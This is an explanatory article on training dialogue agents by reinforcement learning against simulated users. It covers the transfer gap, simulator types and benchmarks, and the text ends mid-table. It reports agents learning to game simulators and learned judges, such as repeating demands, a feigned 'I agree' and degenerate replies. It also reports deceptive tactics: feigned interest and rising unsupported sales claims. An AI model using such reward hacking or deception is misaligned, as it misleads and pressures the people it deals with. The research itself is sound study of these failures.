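# Dialogue agents that exploit simulated users, and conservative offline training as a remedy

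## Training a dialogue agent against a simulated user

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses to complete a task, such as settling a price, booking a hotel room or changing a flight. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. This takes thousands of conversations, so the agent usually practises on a simulated user (also called a user simulator), a second program that plays the human side. Developers have used simulated users since the spoken dialogue systems of the late 1990s, and still do with large language models. A known weakness of this method is that an agent can learn behaviour that earns reward from the simulator but fails with people.

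### Why not copy people, or practise on them?

The obvious way to build a conversational agent is supervised learning, or imitation, which trains a model on transcripts of people doing the task to predict what the human said next. This produces fluent language but not necessarily a good strategy. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain that a transcript may show whether a conversation succeeded but not which move would have been best at each point, so a model fitted to transcripts learns the most frequent strategy rather than the best one.

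The problem is clear in negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to imitate human bargainers, and the networks were fluent but too willing to compromise. They also noticed that a language model's probabilities tend to favor acceptance. There are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counter-offer, so a model that spreads its probability over sentences will often give a plain acceptance a higher probability than any single counter-offer, even when the counter-offer would lead to a better deal.

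Transcripts also cover very little ground. The 2006 survey put a typical annotated collection at around 1,000 dialogues, while one research group of the time was working with a system that distinguished on the order of 10<sup>87</sup> dialogue states. The best strategy may simply not be in the recordings. (Methods do exist for learning a reward-seeking policy from recordings alone, and this thin coverage is their main difficulty.)

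Reinforcement learning gets around the lack of ideal examples, because the designer only has to define success, but it requires a large number of conversations. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues trained a tourist-information system that began by acting at random, and a typical run took 60,000 simulated dialogues. At two minutes each, the same number of conversations would take one person 2,000 hours, and the early ones would make no sense. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) point out that developers would also need new recruits for every training run, which makes routine tuning of the learning settings prohibitively expensive. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2024) note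 that fatigue and learning change how the same person behaves the second time, so nobody can rerun the experiment under identical conditions.

Developers usually train a dialogue agent in two stages. They first build a model of the user, often from a modest set of transcripts, and then let the agent practise on it for as long as they like. Kreyssig and colleagues explain that the simulator can learn by imitation because it should reproduce *typical* behaviour, but imitation can't teach the agent to find *optimal* behaviour. Many projects still start the agent with imitation before moving to reinforcement learning, and *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the common approach.

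### The formal setting

Researchers usually treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts, the state changes, and a reward may follow. The state $s_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, plus anything the agent holds privately, such as its own price limit. The action $a_t$ is the agent's next utterance. Adding that utterance and the user's reply to $s_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$, so the user is the transition function, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The reward $r$ is typically zero until the conversation ends, when the agent receives a score for the deal or the booking. Some designers also subtract a small amount per turn to discourage rambling.

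Replacing a person with a simulator changes only $P$, not the reward rule or the agent's possible utterances. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups simulated users with programs that predict the next web page or a terminal's output, because each takes a state and a candidate action and returns the text that would follow.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing what to say:

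$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

This is the probability that the agent produces utterance $a$ when the conversation so far is $s$. The *expected return* measures how good a policy is:

$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

The expected return $J$ is the average total reward over many conversations of $T$ turns between policy $\pi$ and user $P$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, $J$ is the average final score. The notation here includes $P$, which textbooks often omit, because the same policy can have very different expected returns with a simulator and with people.

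The *Q-function* applies the same idea to a single choice:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect if the agent says $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. A buyer facing an asking price of 245 dollars could compare the Q-value of accepting with that of countering at 225. The true values are unknown, so the agent has to estimate them. One classic method, Q-learning, moves the estimate after each turn towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next utterance $a'$ that looks best in the new state $s'$. In their simplest form, policy-gradient methods don't estimate Q-values. They make the agent's choices in a conversation more likely if the conversation scored above the running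 average, and less likely if it scored below.

The last quantity compares two policies. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the agent's policy from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that imitates human conversation, is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the agent and the reference model give every utterance the same probability, and it grows as the agent favours utterances that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between accepting and countering, and the agent accepts nine times in ten. The divergence is then about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the agent instead puts nine tenths of its probability on a garbled phrase that the reference model would produce once in a thousand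 times, the divergence is about 5.9.

Real systems differ from this picture in two ways. The agent cannot see the user's goal, so it sees only part of the state and has to use the conversation so far in place of the rest. The size of an action also varies between systems. Lewis and colleagues treat each word as an action. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) let the learner choose among *dialogue acts*, short codes such as "propose, price = 150", and leave the wording to a separate component.

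### Four kinds of simulated user

The oldest kind of simulator still in wide use follows hand-written rules. In the agenda-based simulator of Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, each simulated user starts with a goal, such as getting the name, address and phone number of a bar in the centre of town that serves beer. The program turns the goal into a stack of things to say, the *agenda*, and takes the next utterance from the top. If the system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range, the rules put "cheap" on the stack and then a correction about the beer on top of it. The user therefore makes the correction first and gives the price in a later turn. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, built a film-ticket version that can also delete or garble details to mimic a system that misunderstands its customer. Rules are easy to control,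 but somebody has to write them, and *MUSE* (2026) notes that they are hard to extend to new domains.

A second approach trains a neural network on recorded conversations. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (El Asri, He and Suleman, 2016) uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict the user's next dialogue acts from the dialogue history. The simulator of Kreyssig and colleagues instead generates sentences word by word. At each turn it encodes what the system just did, which of the user's questions are still open, what the system has got wrong and the user's preferences. The simulated user's goal can also change during the conversation. For example, a diner who wants Eritrean food in the south of the city may switch to Spanish on learning that no such restaurant exists. In negotiation, the simulated user is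 often an imitation-trained copy of the agent. Lewis and colleagues used such a copy as a *frozen partner*, whose parameters stay fixed while the agent learns.

Large language models allow a much quicker method, which is to instruct a general-purpose model to play the customer. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, uses a prompt with the usual parts, which are a task description, an optional persona, what the user is looking for, and the conversation so far. One of its two variants asks the model separately, before each turn, whether to continue or stop. A typical instruction in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) casts the model as Mei Davis, a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also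 in debt, sad and "very brief".

These models were trained to be helpful assistants, though, and real customers don't behave like assistants. The fourth kind therefore fine-tunes a language model on the human side of real chats. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model, UserLM-8b, to produce the person's turns. Each training example includes a one-line summary of what the person wanted, which makes it possible to steer the simulator towards a task. The summary leaves out details because the model would merely repeat a complete one. The model also learns to end the conversation with a special marker. Given the intent of solving a particular coding problem, it might open with a loose paraphrase of the problem and supply the missing requirements in later turns.

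Researchers currently build user simulators both by prompting language models and by fine-tuning them. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares prompted models such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K2.6 with several fine-tuned simulators, including HumanLM, which was trained with reinforcement learning to match users' goals, opinions and emotions.

### The tasks

In Lewis and colleagues' game Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. For example, in a pool of one book, two hats and three balls, the first player might value the book at 8, each hat at 1 and the balls at nothing, while the second values the book at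 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. If the first takes the book and the second takes everything else, they score 8 and 9. The players chat freely until one of them signals a deal, and then each separately records the split. Both get zero if their records disagree or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns. The accompanying dataset contains 5,808 human dialogues.

He and colleagues wanted richer dialogue than bargaining over hats and balls allows. Their CraigslistBargain uses 1,402 advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist, for items such as cars, furniture and phones. A buyer and a seller both see the listing price, and the buyer has a private target of 50, 70 or 90 percent of it. Either side can make a formal offer, which the other accepts or rejects, and either can walk away. For reinforcement learning, they define a score that is linear in the final price. The seller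 gets 1 at the listing price, the buyer gets 1 at the target, and both get 0 halfway between, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The penalty for failing to agree is 1 point. In one of the 6,682 human dialogues, a television listed at 275 dollars, with a buyer's target of 192, sells for 225 including delivery. The buyer scores about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. The score doesn't include the free delivery, which the two people also bargained over.

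*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 10,438 written dialogues between a tourist and an information clerk, with crowd workers playing both parts. (In this "Wizard of Oz" method, a person does the job that a machine will later do.) The dialogues span seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police. A tourist might need a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday. The same tourist might then want a table at 18:30 at a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is none. The details that the clerk must collect, such as area or price range, are called *slots*. Because MultiWOZ contains only recorded dialogues, anyone who wants to train an agent on it by reinforcement learning has to add a simulated tourist and a reward. Schatzmann, Thomson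 and colleagues gave 20 points for success and subtracted 1 for every turn, which is typical of booking tasks.

In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an online shop or an airline, and a prompted language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and software tools for looking up and changing database records. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome *and* the agent has told the customer every required fact; otherwise it is 0. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, cannot have everything she asks for because the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent succeeds if its only change to the records is the return of the water bottle and its messages contain both savings figures, 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss misconduct, such as issuing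 the return before the customer has confirmed it.

The metric pass^k measures reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in *all* $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, and attempts are independent, its pass^8 is about 43 percent.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The simulated user holds a mock phone with its own settings. If airplane mode is blocking the connection, the agent cannot switch it off and has to talk the customer through doing so. The phone also limits what the simulator can make up, because the answer to a question about the status bar comes from the phone's recorded state. A program combines small faults like this one into 2,285 tasks, of which the standard test uses 114. Some of the simulated customers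 have little technical knowledge. Success depends on the final state, for instance whether mobile data works again. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains tool-using agents by reinforcement learning in conversation with users, is tested on both benchmarks.

Sierra, the company behind the two benchmarks, released a successor called *𝜏³-Bench* on March 18, 2026. It adds a banking domain and spoken conversations, and it corrects errors in the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, some of which listed the wrong actions as correct. Scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

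## Why training against a learned user model rewards its errors

Reinforcement learning raises the agent's average score with the simulated user, however the agent earns it. Part of the score comes from moves that would also work on people, and part may come from differences between the simulator and people. The training algorithm cannot distinguish the two because it uses only simulated conversations.

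### The transfer gap as a covariance

The *transfer gap* of a policy is its expected return with the training partner minus its expected return with the partners it meets afterwards:

$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}}) - J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}})$$

$P_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator, and $P_{\text{dep}}$ is the people or programs the agent talks to in deployment. Rearranging gives $J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}}) = J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}}) + \Delta(\pi)$. Training maximises the left-hand side, so it rewards a one-point increase in $\Delta(\pi)$ as much as a one-point increase in $J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}})$, which is real improvement.

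Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call this gap the "static-counterpart mismatch" and work out in an appendix what it consists of. Let $\tau$ be a complete conversation and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. The probability of $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of all its turns. The same agent speaks in training and in deployment, so its turns cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and only the user's replies remain:

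$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid \pi, P_{\text{dep}})}{p(\tau \mid \pi, P_{\text{sim}})} = \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{dep}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

A weight of 0.5 means the conversation is half as common in deployment as in training. Small differences multiply over a long conversation. If each of ten user replies is 1.2 times as likely from the simulator as from a person, the whole conversation is about six times as likely in training. When there are several deployment partners, $\bar w(\tau)$ is the average of their weights.

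The rest takes three lines, in which every average runs over training conversations:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}}) &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\bar w(\tau)\, R(\tau)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\bar w(\tau)]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[R(\tau)] + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{sim}}(R, \bar w) \\
&= J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}}) + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{sim}}(R, \bar w)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line counts each training conversation as often as it would occur in deployment. The second uses the definition of covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The third holds because the average weight is 1: a conversation's training probability times its weight is its deployment probability, and those add up to 1. Rearranging gives

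$$\Delta(\pi) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{sim}}(R,\; 1 - \bar w)$$

The quantity $1 - \bar w$ is large for conversations that are rare in deployment, so the gap is positive exactly when the agent's high-scoring conversations tend to be ones that real partners rarely produce. Errors that are uncorrelated with reward don't affect the gap. For example, a simulated customer who says "thank you" too often is unrealistic, but the average score is still right if the extra thanks are uncorrelated with the score. The covariance can be negative, in which case the agent does better in deployment than in training.

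The step in the derivation that sets the average weight to 1 requires that the simulator could produce any reply a deployment partner might. Wang and colleagues assume the converse, that every deployment partner could produce any reply the simulator can. Language models that sample from their full vocabulary satisfy both conditions, since they give every sentence some probability. But people may well say things that a particular simulator never would. If a share $q$ of the conversations with people contains such a reply, and those conversations earn $R_{\text{off}}$ on average, the gap has an extra term, $q\,(J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}}) - R_{\text{off}})$. For example, if a simulator always accepts a demand worth 8 points but people refuse it half the time, the reward never varies in training, so the covariance is zero. The agent earns 8 in training and 4 with people, and the extra term accounts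 for all of the difference.

Nobody can calculate $\bar w$ for people, because nobody knows the probability that a person would say a given sentence. The formula explains where a gap comes from, but measuring one still requires letting the agent talk to people.

### Two bargaining tactics

Suppose a negotiating agent can either repeat its demand until the other side gives in, or propose a compromise. If the other side refuses, the agent gets nothing.

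| | Repeat the demand | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Points if the other side accepts | 8 | 6 |
| Simulator's acceptance rate | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| People's acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected return in training | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected return with people | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Transfer gap | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Training finds 7.2 against 5.7 and settles on repetition. With people, compromise would have been better, by 5.4 to 4.0.

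The covariance formula gives the same gap. For repetition, an accepted demand has weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a refused one has 0.5/0.1, or 5. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, so $1 - \bar w$ averages zero and the covariance is the average of $R \times (1 - \bar w)$. Refusals earn nothing, so they contribute zero, and acceptances contribute 0.9 × 8 × 0.44, which is 3.2.

The gap of 3.2 measures how misleading the training score is. Training on this simulator loses only 1.4 points, because the alternative, compromise, was worth 5.4 rather than 7.2. A gap can also exist without any loss. A simulator that overrated both tactics by 3 points would produce large gaps and still lead to the right choice. So would one that put the acceptance rate for repetition at 0.7, which is 20 percentage points too high, because repetition would then score 5.6 in training, just below compromise.

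Current language models do make errors of this kind. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulated customer the real conversation up to some point, asked for the next message, and had another model classify the real and simulated messages on the same scale. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of the simulated customers were weighing up the offer, compared with 45 percent of the real ones. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones did. The simulator invented almost no purchases, so it overstated interest rather than final acceptance. The comparison covers single replies, not an agent trained on them, but any reward that depends on the customer's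 apparent interest would favour pressure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar "easy mode" in customer-service tests.

### Problems with similar symptoms

Several different faults can make an agent score well in training but badly with people, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

*Simulator exploitation* is the fault in the bargaining example. The simulated user reacts differently from a person, even though the rules of the game are right and the agent's English may be perfect. In practice, negotiation agents have learned to repeat a demand as in the example. A more recent variety involves sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with whatever they are told. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent trained on a sycophantic simulator can learn to win its approval instead of completing the task.

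*Language drift* is a change in the agent's own use of language. A reward for closing a deal doesn't depend on correct grammar, or on "hat" continuing to mean a hat, so training doesn't correct changes in wording that leave the reward unchanged. The agent's offers may remain sensible while people can no longer understand them. A KL penalty discourages drift more strongly than exploitation, because garbled phrases raise the divergence from the reference model far more than accepting offers too often does. A penalty strong enough to stop garbling may therefore have little effect on a bad bargaining tactic.

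When both sides learn, they can also develop *private conventions*, habits that work because each has adapted to the other. A frozen partner cannot adapt in this way. Wang and colleagues trained two agents together on Deal or No Deal. The pair reached agreement in 97.4 percent of games, compared with an average of 71.3 percent when each agent played against a copy of itself. Both also did well with unfamiliar models, so they had learned some general skill along with the conventions, but we cannot tell from their joint score how much of each they had learned.

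*Exploitation of a learned judge* is a fault in the reward. The designer has a model grade the conversation instead of checking a price or a database, and the agent learns to produce what the model overrates. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues isolated this problem by leaving out the simulated user. They gave the chatbot Blenderbot contexts from recorded conversations and rewarded each reply with the score from an automatic quality metric. They tried six metrics on three collections of dialogues, ran each combination ten times and kept the highest-scoring run.

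The chatbot settled on degenerate strategies, most often giving one fixed reply to everything. Under the MAUDE metric, trained on everyday conversations, it answered every message by hoping things would work out and asking "What kind of car did you get?" This scored 0.985, while replies written by people scored 0.898. Under another metric, ATT, its reply to people chatting about themselves was a string of exclamation marks, digits, asterisks and swearing, which scored 0.813 against 0.0024 for people. In other runs the chatbot copied the other speaker's words or put some of them into a fixed template. The learned strategy outscored the human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. Deriu and colleagues had chosen these metrics because their scores correlated well with human ratings, but that correlation was measured on ordinary replies, and training moved the chatbot far from those. *Goodhart's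 Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern across many simple environments, where optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point lowers performance on the true goal.

A designer who trains with both a simulated user and a learned judge can have both faults at once. If $\hat R$ is the judge's score and $R$ the true reward, the difference between the training score and the true return with people is

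$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\hat R - R] + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{sim}}(R,\; 1 - \bar w)$$

The first term is the judge's error and the second is the user model's. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) prefer to check the final state of a database, as τ-bench does, because an agent can learn to produce a convincing conversation without carrying out the task. This check largely removes the first term but does not reduce the second, because the customer who agreed to the database change was still simulated.

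### Tactics that also work on people

Some undesirable behaviour does not depend on errors in the simulator. Suppose a seller agent describes a scratched phone as flawless, and people believe this exactly as often as the simulated buyer does. Then $\bar w$ is 1 for every conversation, the covariance is zero, and the agent earns as much from people as it did in training. A more accurate simulator would not discourage the lie. If the original simulated buyer had believed the lie less often than people do, the agent would learn to lie by training against a more accurate one.

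Wang and colleagues' telephone sales experiment gives some reason for concern. They had a model check the sales agent's statements against the information it had about the customer and the car. For agents built on a model with 9 billion parameters, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 2.5 percent after imitation of real calls to between 8.5 and 13.5 percent after reinforcement learning, depending on the training partner. With a smaller model, the rate rose sharply in two cases and fell slightly in a third. The customers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't establish that these claims would persuade people. It also doesn't establish that they caused the extra sales. If such claims do work on people, the remedy has to be a different reward, such as one that penalizes false statements, or a limit on what the agent may say.

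### Why accuracy on recorded conversations does not limit the damage

Developers usually fit a simulator by maximizing the probability it assigns to the replies in recorded conversations. This makes it accurate on average over those conversations, but training the agent then changes which conversations take place.

Suppose the negotiators in the recordings repeated a demand in one conversation out of 100 and compromised in the other 99. The simulator from the bargaining example overstates acceptance by 5 percentage points after a compromise and by 40 after a repeated demand, so its average error on the recordings is about 5 points. An agent trained on it repeats the demand every time, so the same simulator's average error in the agent's conversations is 40 points.

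Researchers in robotics and control encountered this problem before the current generation of dialogue agents appeared. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step did not always correlate with the performance of the controller that used it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, noted that an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. For dialogue, *MIMESIS* (2026) recommends judging a simulator both by how closely it resembles people and by how well agents trained with it perform with other partners.

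Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, state precisely what average accuracy can guarantee. In simplified form, their bound is

$$\max_{\pi} \left| J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}}) - J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}}) \right| \;\le\; \kappa \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\, C(s,a)\, D(s,a) \,\right]$$

$D$ is the distance between the real and simulated distributions of what happens next, and $C$ is the largest loss of reward an error there can cause. The *coverage constant* $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a situation more often than the recordings do. In the example it is 100, since an agent can repeat the demand in every conversation but it appears in only one in 100 recorded conversations. The average on the right is 0.99 × 6 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 8 × 0.4, about 0.33 points, so the bound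 is about 33 points. No conversation earns more than 8 points, so the bound rules out nothing. If the recordings contained no repeated demands, no finite $\kappa$ would exist and there would be no guarantee. This is usual in dialogue, where a few thousand transcripts cover a tiny part of what an agent might say.

Dann and colleagues propose a different goal for the simulator, which is to make the largest transfer gap of any policy as small as possible:

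$$\min_{P_{\text{sim}}} \max_{\pi} \left| J(\pi, P_{\text{dep}}) - J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}}) \right|$$

A simulator built this way can leave out details that don't affect reward, such as a television showing static in the background, and use its capacity to model the situations an agent could exploit. But finding those situations is circular, because the developer needs data on the exploits and doesn't know what they are until an agent has found them.

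Dann and colleagues propose training a second agent whose reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error. This agent acts in the real environment and learns to reach the situations that the simulator predicts worst. The developer adds the results to the data, refits the simulator and repeats the process. They prove that the transfer gap of any policy is at most a constant times the largest total error such an agent can accumulate. This bound may be loose, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

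They tested the method on standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. After a million steps of data collection, they trained new policies entirely inside the simulators. Policies trained with their method came close to the best achievable performance in all four tasks. Policies trained in simulators fitted the ordinary way, to data from a reward-seeking agent, failed in three. A separate test on a pendulum showed that reducing average error is a different goal from reducing error in the sensitive regions. The new simulator's average error was higher than the ordinary one's (0.076 against 0.055), but its error in the sensitive regions was less than half as large (0.081 against 0.178).

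The "real" environments in these experiments were physics programs that could easily run a million steps. The equivalent for a dialogue agent would be many conversations between people and an agent designed to provoke the replies that the simulator gets wrong, but developers use a simulator to avoid needing so many human conversations. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes developers can collect new samples from the real environment, and they did not test it on language. They suggest that developers with a fixed set of recordings could give more weight to the informative ones, but they did not try this. Reweighting also cannot show how a person would reply to something that nobody in the recordings said.

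## Negotiation agents that beat their simulated partner but not people

Bargaining games show the transfer gap clearly because an agent earns points whether it plays its training partner or a person. The original example is a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, which used Deal or No Deal, a game in which players divide books, hats and balls. Their most heavily optimised agent earned about twice as many points as its simulated partner, but it reached a deal with people in little more than half of its games.

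### How the 2017 agents learned

The researchers began with the game's human dialogues, in which crowd workers agreed on a split 80 percent of the time and averaged 6.0 points out of 10. They turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side, and trained a recurrent network to predict every word, including the other player's. The network also takes in the player's item values, so its predictions depend on what that player wants. Another part of the network predicts the final split from the finished conversation.

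They then made two copies of this imitation model. One stayed frozen and acted as the simulated partner, because updating both copies had led the language away from human English. The other learned by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, over 4,086 simulated games. After each game, every word the agent had produced received roughly this weight:

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

Here $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is the running average of its past scores, $T$ is the length of the dialogue in words and $t$ is the word's position. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.95. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 5, the last word gets a weight of 3 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.1, and the update makes both more likely in the same context. After every four of these updates, the researchers made one imitation update on the human dialogues to keep the agent's wording close to human English.

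A separate technique, *dialogue rollouts*, makes the agent plan before it speaks. The agent drafts ten candidate messages and simulates five complete continuations of the conversation for each. It scores each continuation by multiplying the points it would earn by the model's probability for that split, then sends the candidate with the highest average score. The agent's own network writes both sides of these simulations, so planning also depends on a learned imitation of people. If that imitation gives in too easily, it will mislead the planner even without reinforcement learning.

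### Scores with the simulator and with people

The researchers tested four agents on scenarios kept out of training, against the imitation model and crowd workers. They told the workers that their partners were human. The table lists the agent's points first and counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Points against the simulator | Agreement | Points against people | Agreement | Transfer gap |
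|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 3.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with the simulator and lowered it with people, whether or not the agent also planned. For an agent that didn't plan, the score rose by 1.7 points in simulation and fell by 0.4 with people. For an agent that planned, it rose by 1.0 and fell by 0.6. Only the agent that planned without reinforcement learning scored higher with people than the one trained by imitation alone.

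Lewis and colleagues concluded that their goal-driven agents also outperformed imitation with people, which is true of the deals that the agents closed. The agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points per deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, and scored higher than its human partners. But when failed negotiations are counted, it averaged 4.6, no better than the imitation agent's 4.7. It still outscored its partners because they averaged 4.2, while people who negotiated with the imitation agent averaged 5.8.

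This agent scored lower with people than with the simulator mainly because it reached fewer deals. Against the simulator, it reached a deal in 94.4 percent of its games and averaged 8.8 points per deal. With people, it averaged 8.0 points per deal, so if it had reached deals as often, its average across all games would have been about 7.6 instead of 4.6. Failed deals therefore account for about 3 points of the 3.7-point drop, and slightly worse terms account for the rest. In 82 percent of the deals it reached with people, neither side could have done better without the other doing worse, compared with 77 percent in games between two people.

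Within months, Laroche (2017) interpreted the results in *The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game* as a sign that negotiation skills learned on simulated users are hard to transfer to real ones, even when the simulator has learned from human data.

### Three tactics from Deal or No Deal

The agents often rephrased the same demand at every turn. The imitation model tended to give in, while people often preferred to leave with nothing. The tactic depends on simulator error, though it sometimes worked on people too. In one game, the agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It asked for the book and the hat, was refused, and asked again. The person then accepted, scoring 6 from the balls to the agent's 10. Repeating the demand worked here because it already left the person something valuable.

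The agents also opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from a pattern in the transcripts, where messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end and the other player rarely bargains any further. This tactic also relies on an error in the simulator. A model of those transcripts would predict that the bargaining is over, whatever the rest of the message contains, but people noticed the counter-offer and found the habit frustrating.

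A third tactic was to feign interest in items the agent didn't value and then give them up as a concession. In one game, only the two hats had value to the agent, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to take just the hats. The person agreed and scored 6, and the agent scored the maximum of 10. This tactic doesn't depend on simulator error, because neither a person nor a simulator can see the agent's private values. The researchers found "numerous cases" but gave no rate, so we don't know how much the tactic added to the scores.

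The agent's English remained largely intact. Lewis and colleagues measured how well each model predicted messages written by people, using *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step. Reinforcement learning raised it only from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers also read the new sentences their models produced and found the overwhelming majority fluent. The agents lost deals with people mainly because of what they asked for and how long they insisted on it.

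### Separating strategy from wording

He and colleagues tested whether an agent would behave better if reinforcement learning could change its strategy but not its sentences. Their system has three parts:

- A *parser* uses hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into a dialogue act, of which there are fewer than ten types.
- A *manager* chooses the next act from the sequence of acts so far. Reinforcement learning changes only this part.
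- A *generator* finds human-written sentences that served the same purpose in a similar context, picks one, and fills in the price.

The manager first learned to imitate the acts in human dialogues. The researchers then trained it for 5,000 dialogues against a frozen imitation model, with one of three rewards. The *utility* reward was the agent's own gain from the deal, the *fairness* reward favoured equal gains for both sides, and the *length* reward was the number of messages. They also trained word-by-word agents with the same rewards. To keep the comparison even, they left out the imitation updates and planning that Lewis and colleagues used.

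The word-by-word agents collapsed into a few stock phrases. On CraigslistBargain, the three most frequent sentences made up 81.6 percent of what the utility agent said and 100 percent of what the fairness and length agents said. The utility agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. On Deal or No Deal, such agents typically chose an offer and repeated one line, such as "i need the ball." The fairness agent was an exception, because most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them quickly. Without the imitation updates, very little in the training constrained the wording.

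The dialogue-act agents remained readable, but they still refused to compromise. Crowd workers bargained with each system and then rated, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The CraigslistBargain results were:

| Partner | Human-likeness | Agreement | Average utility |
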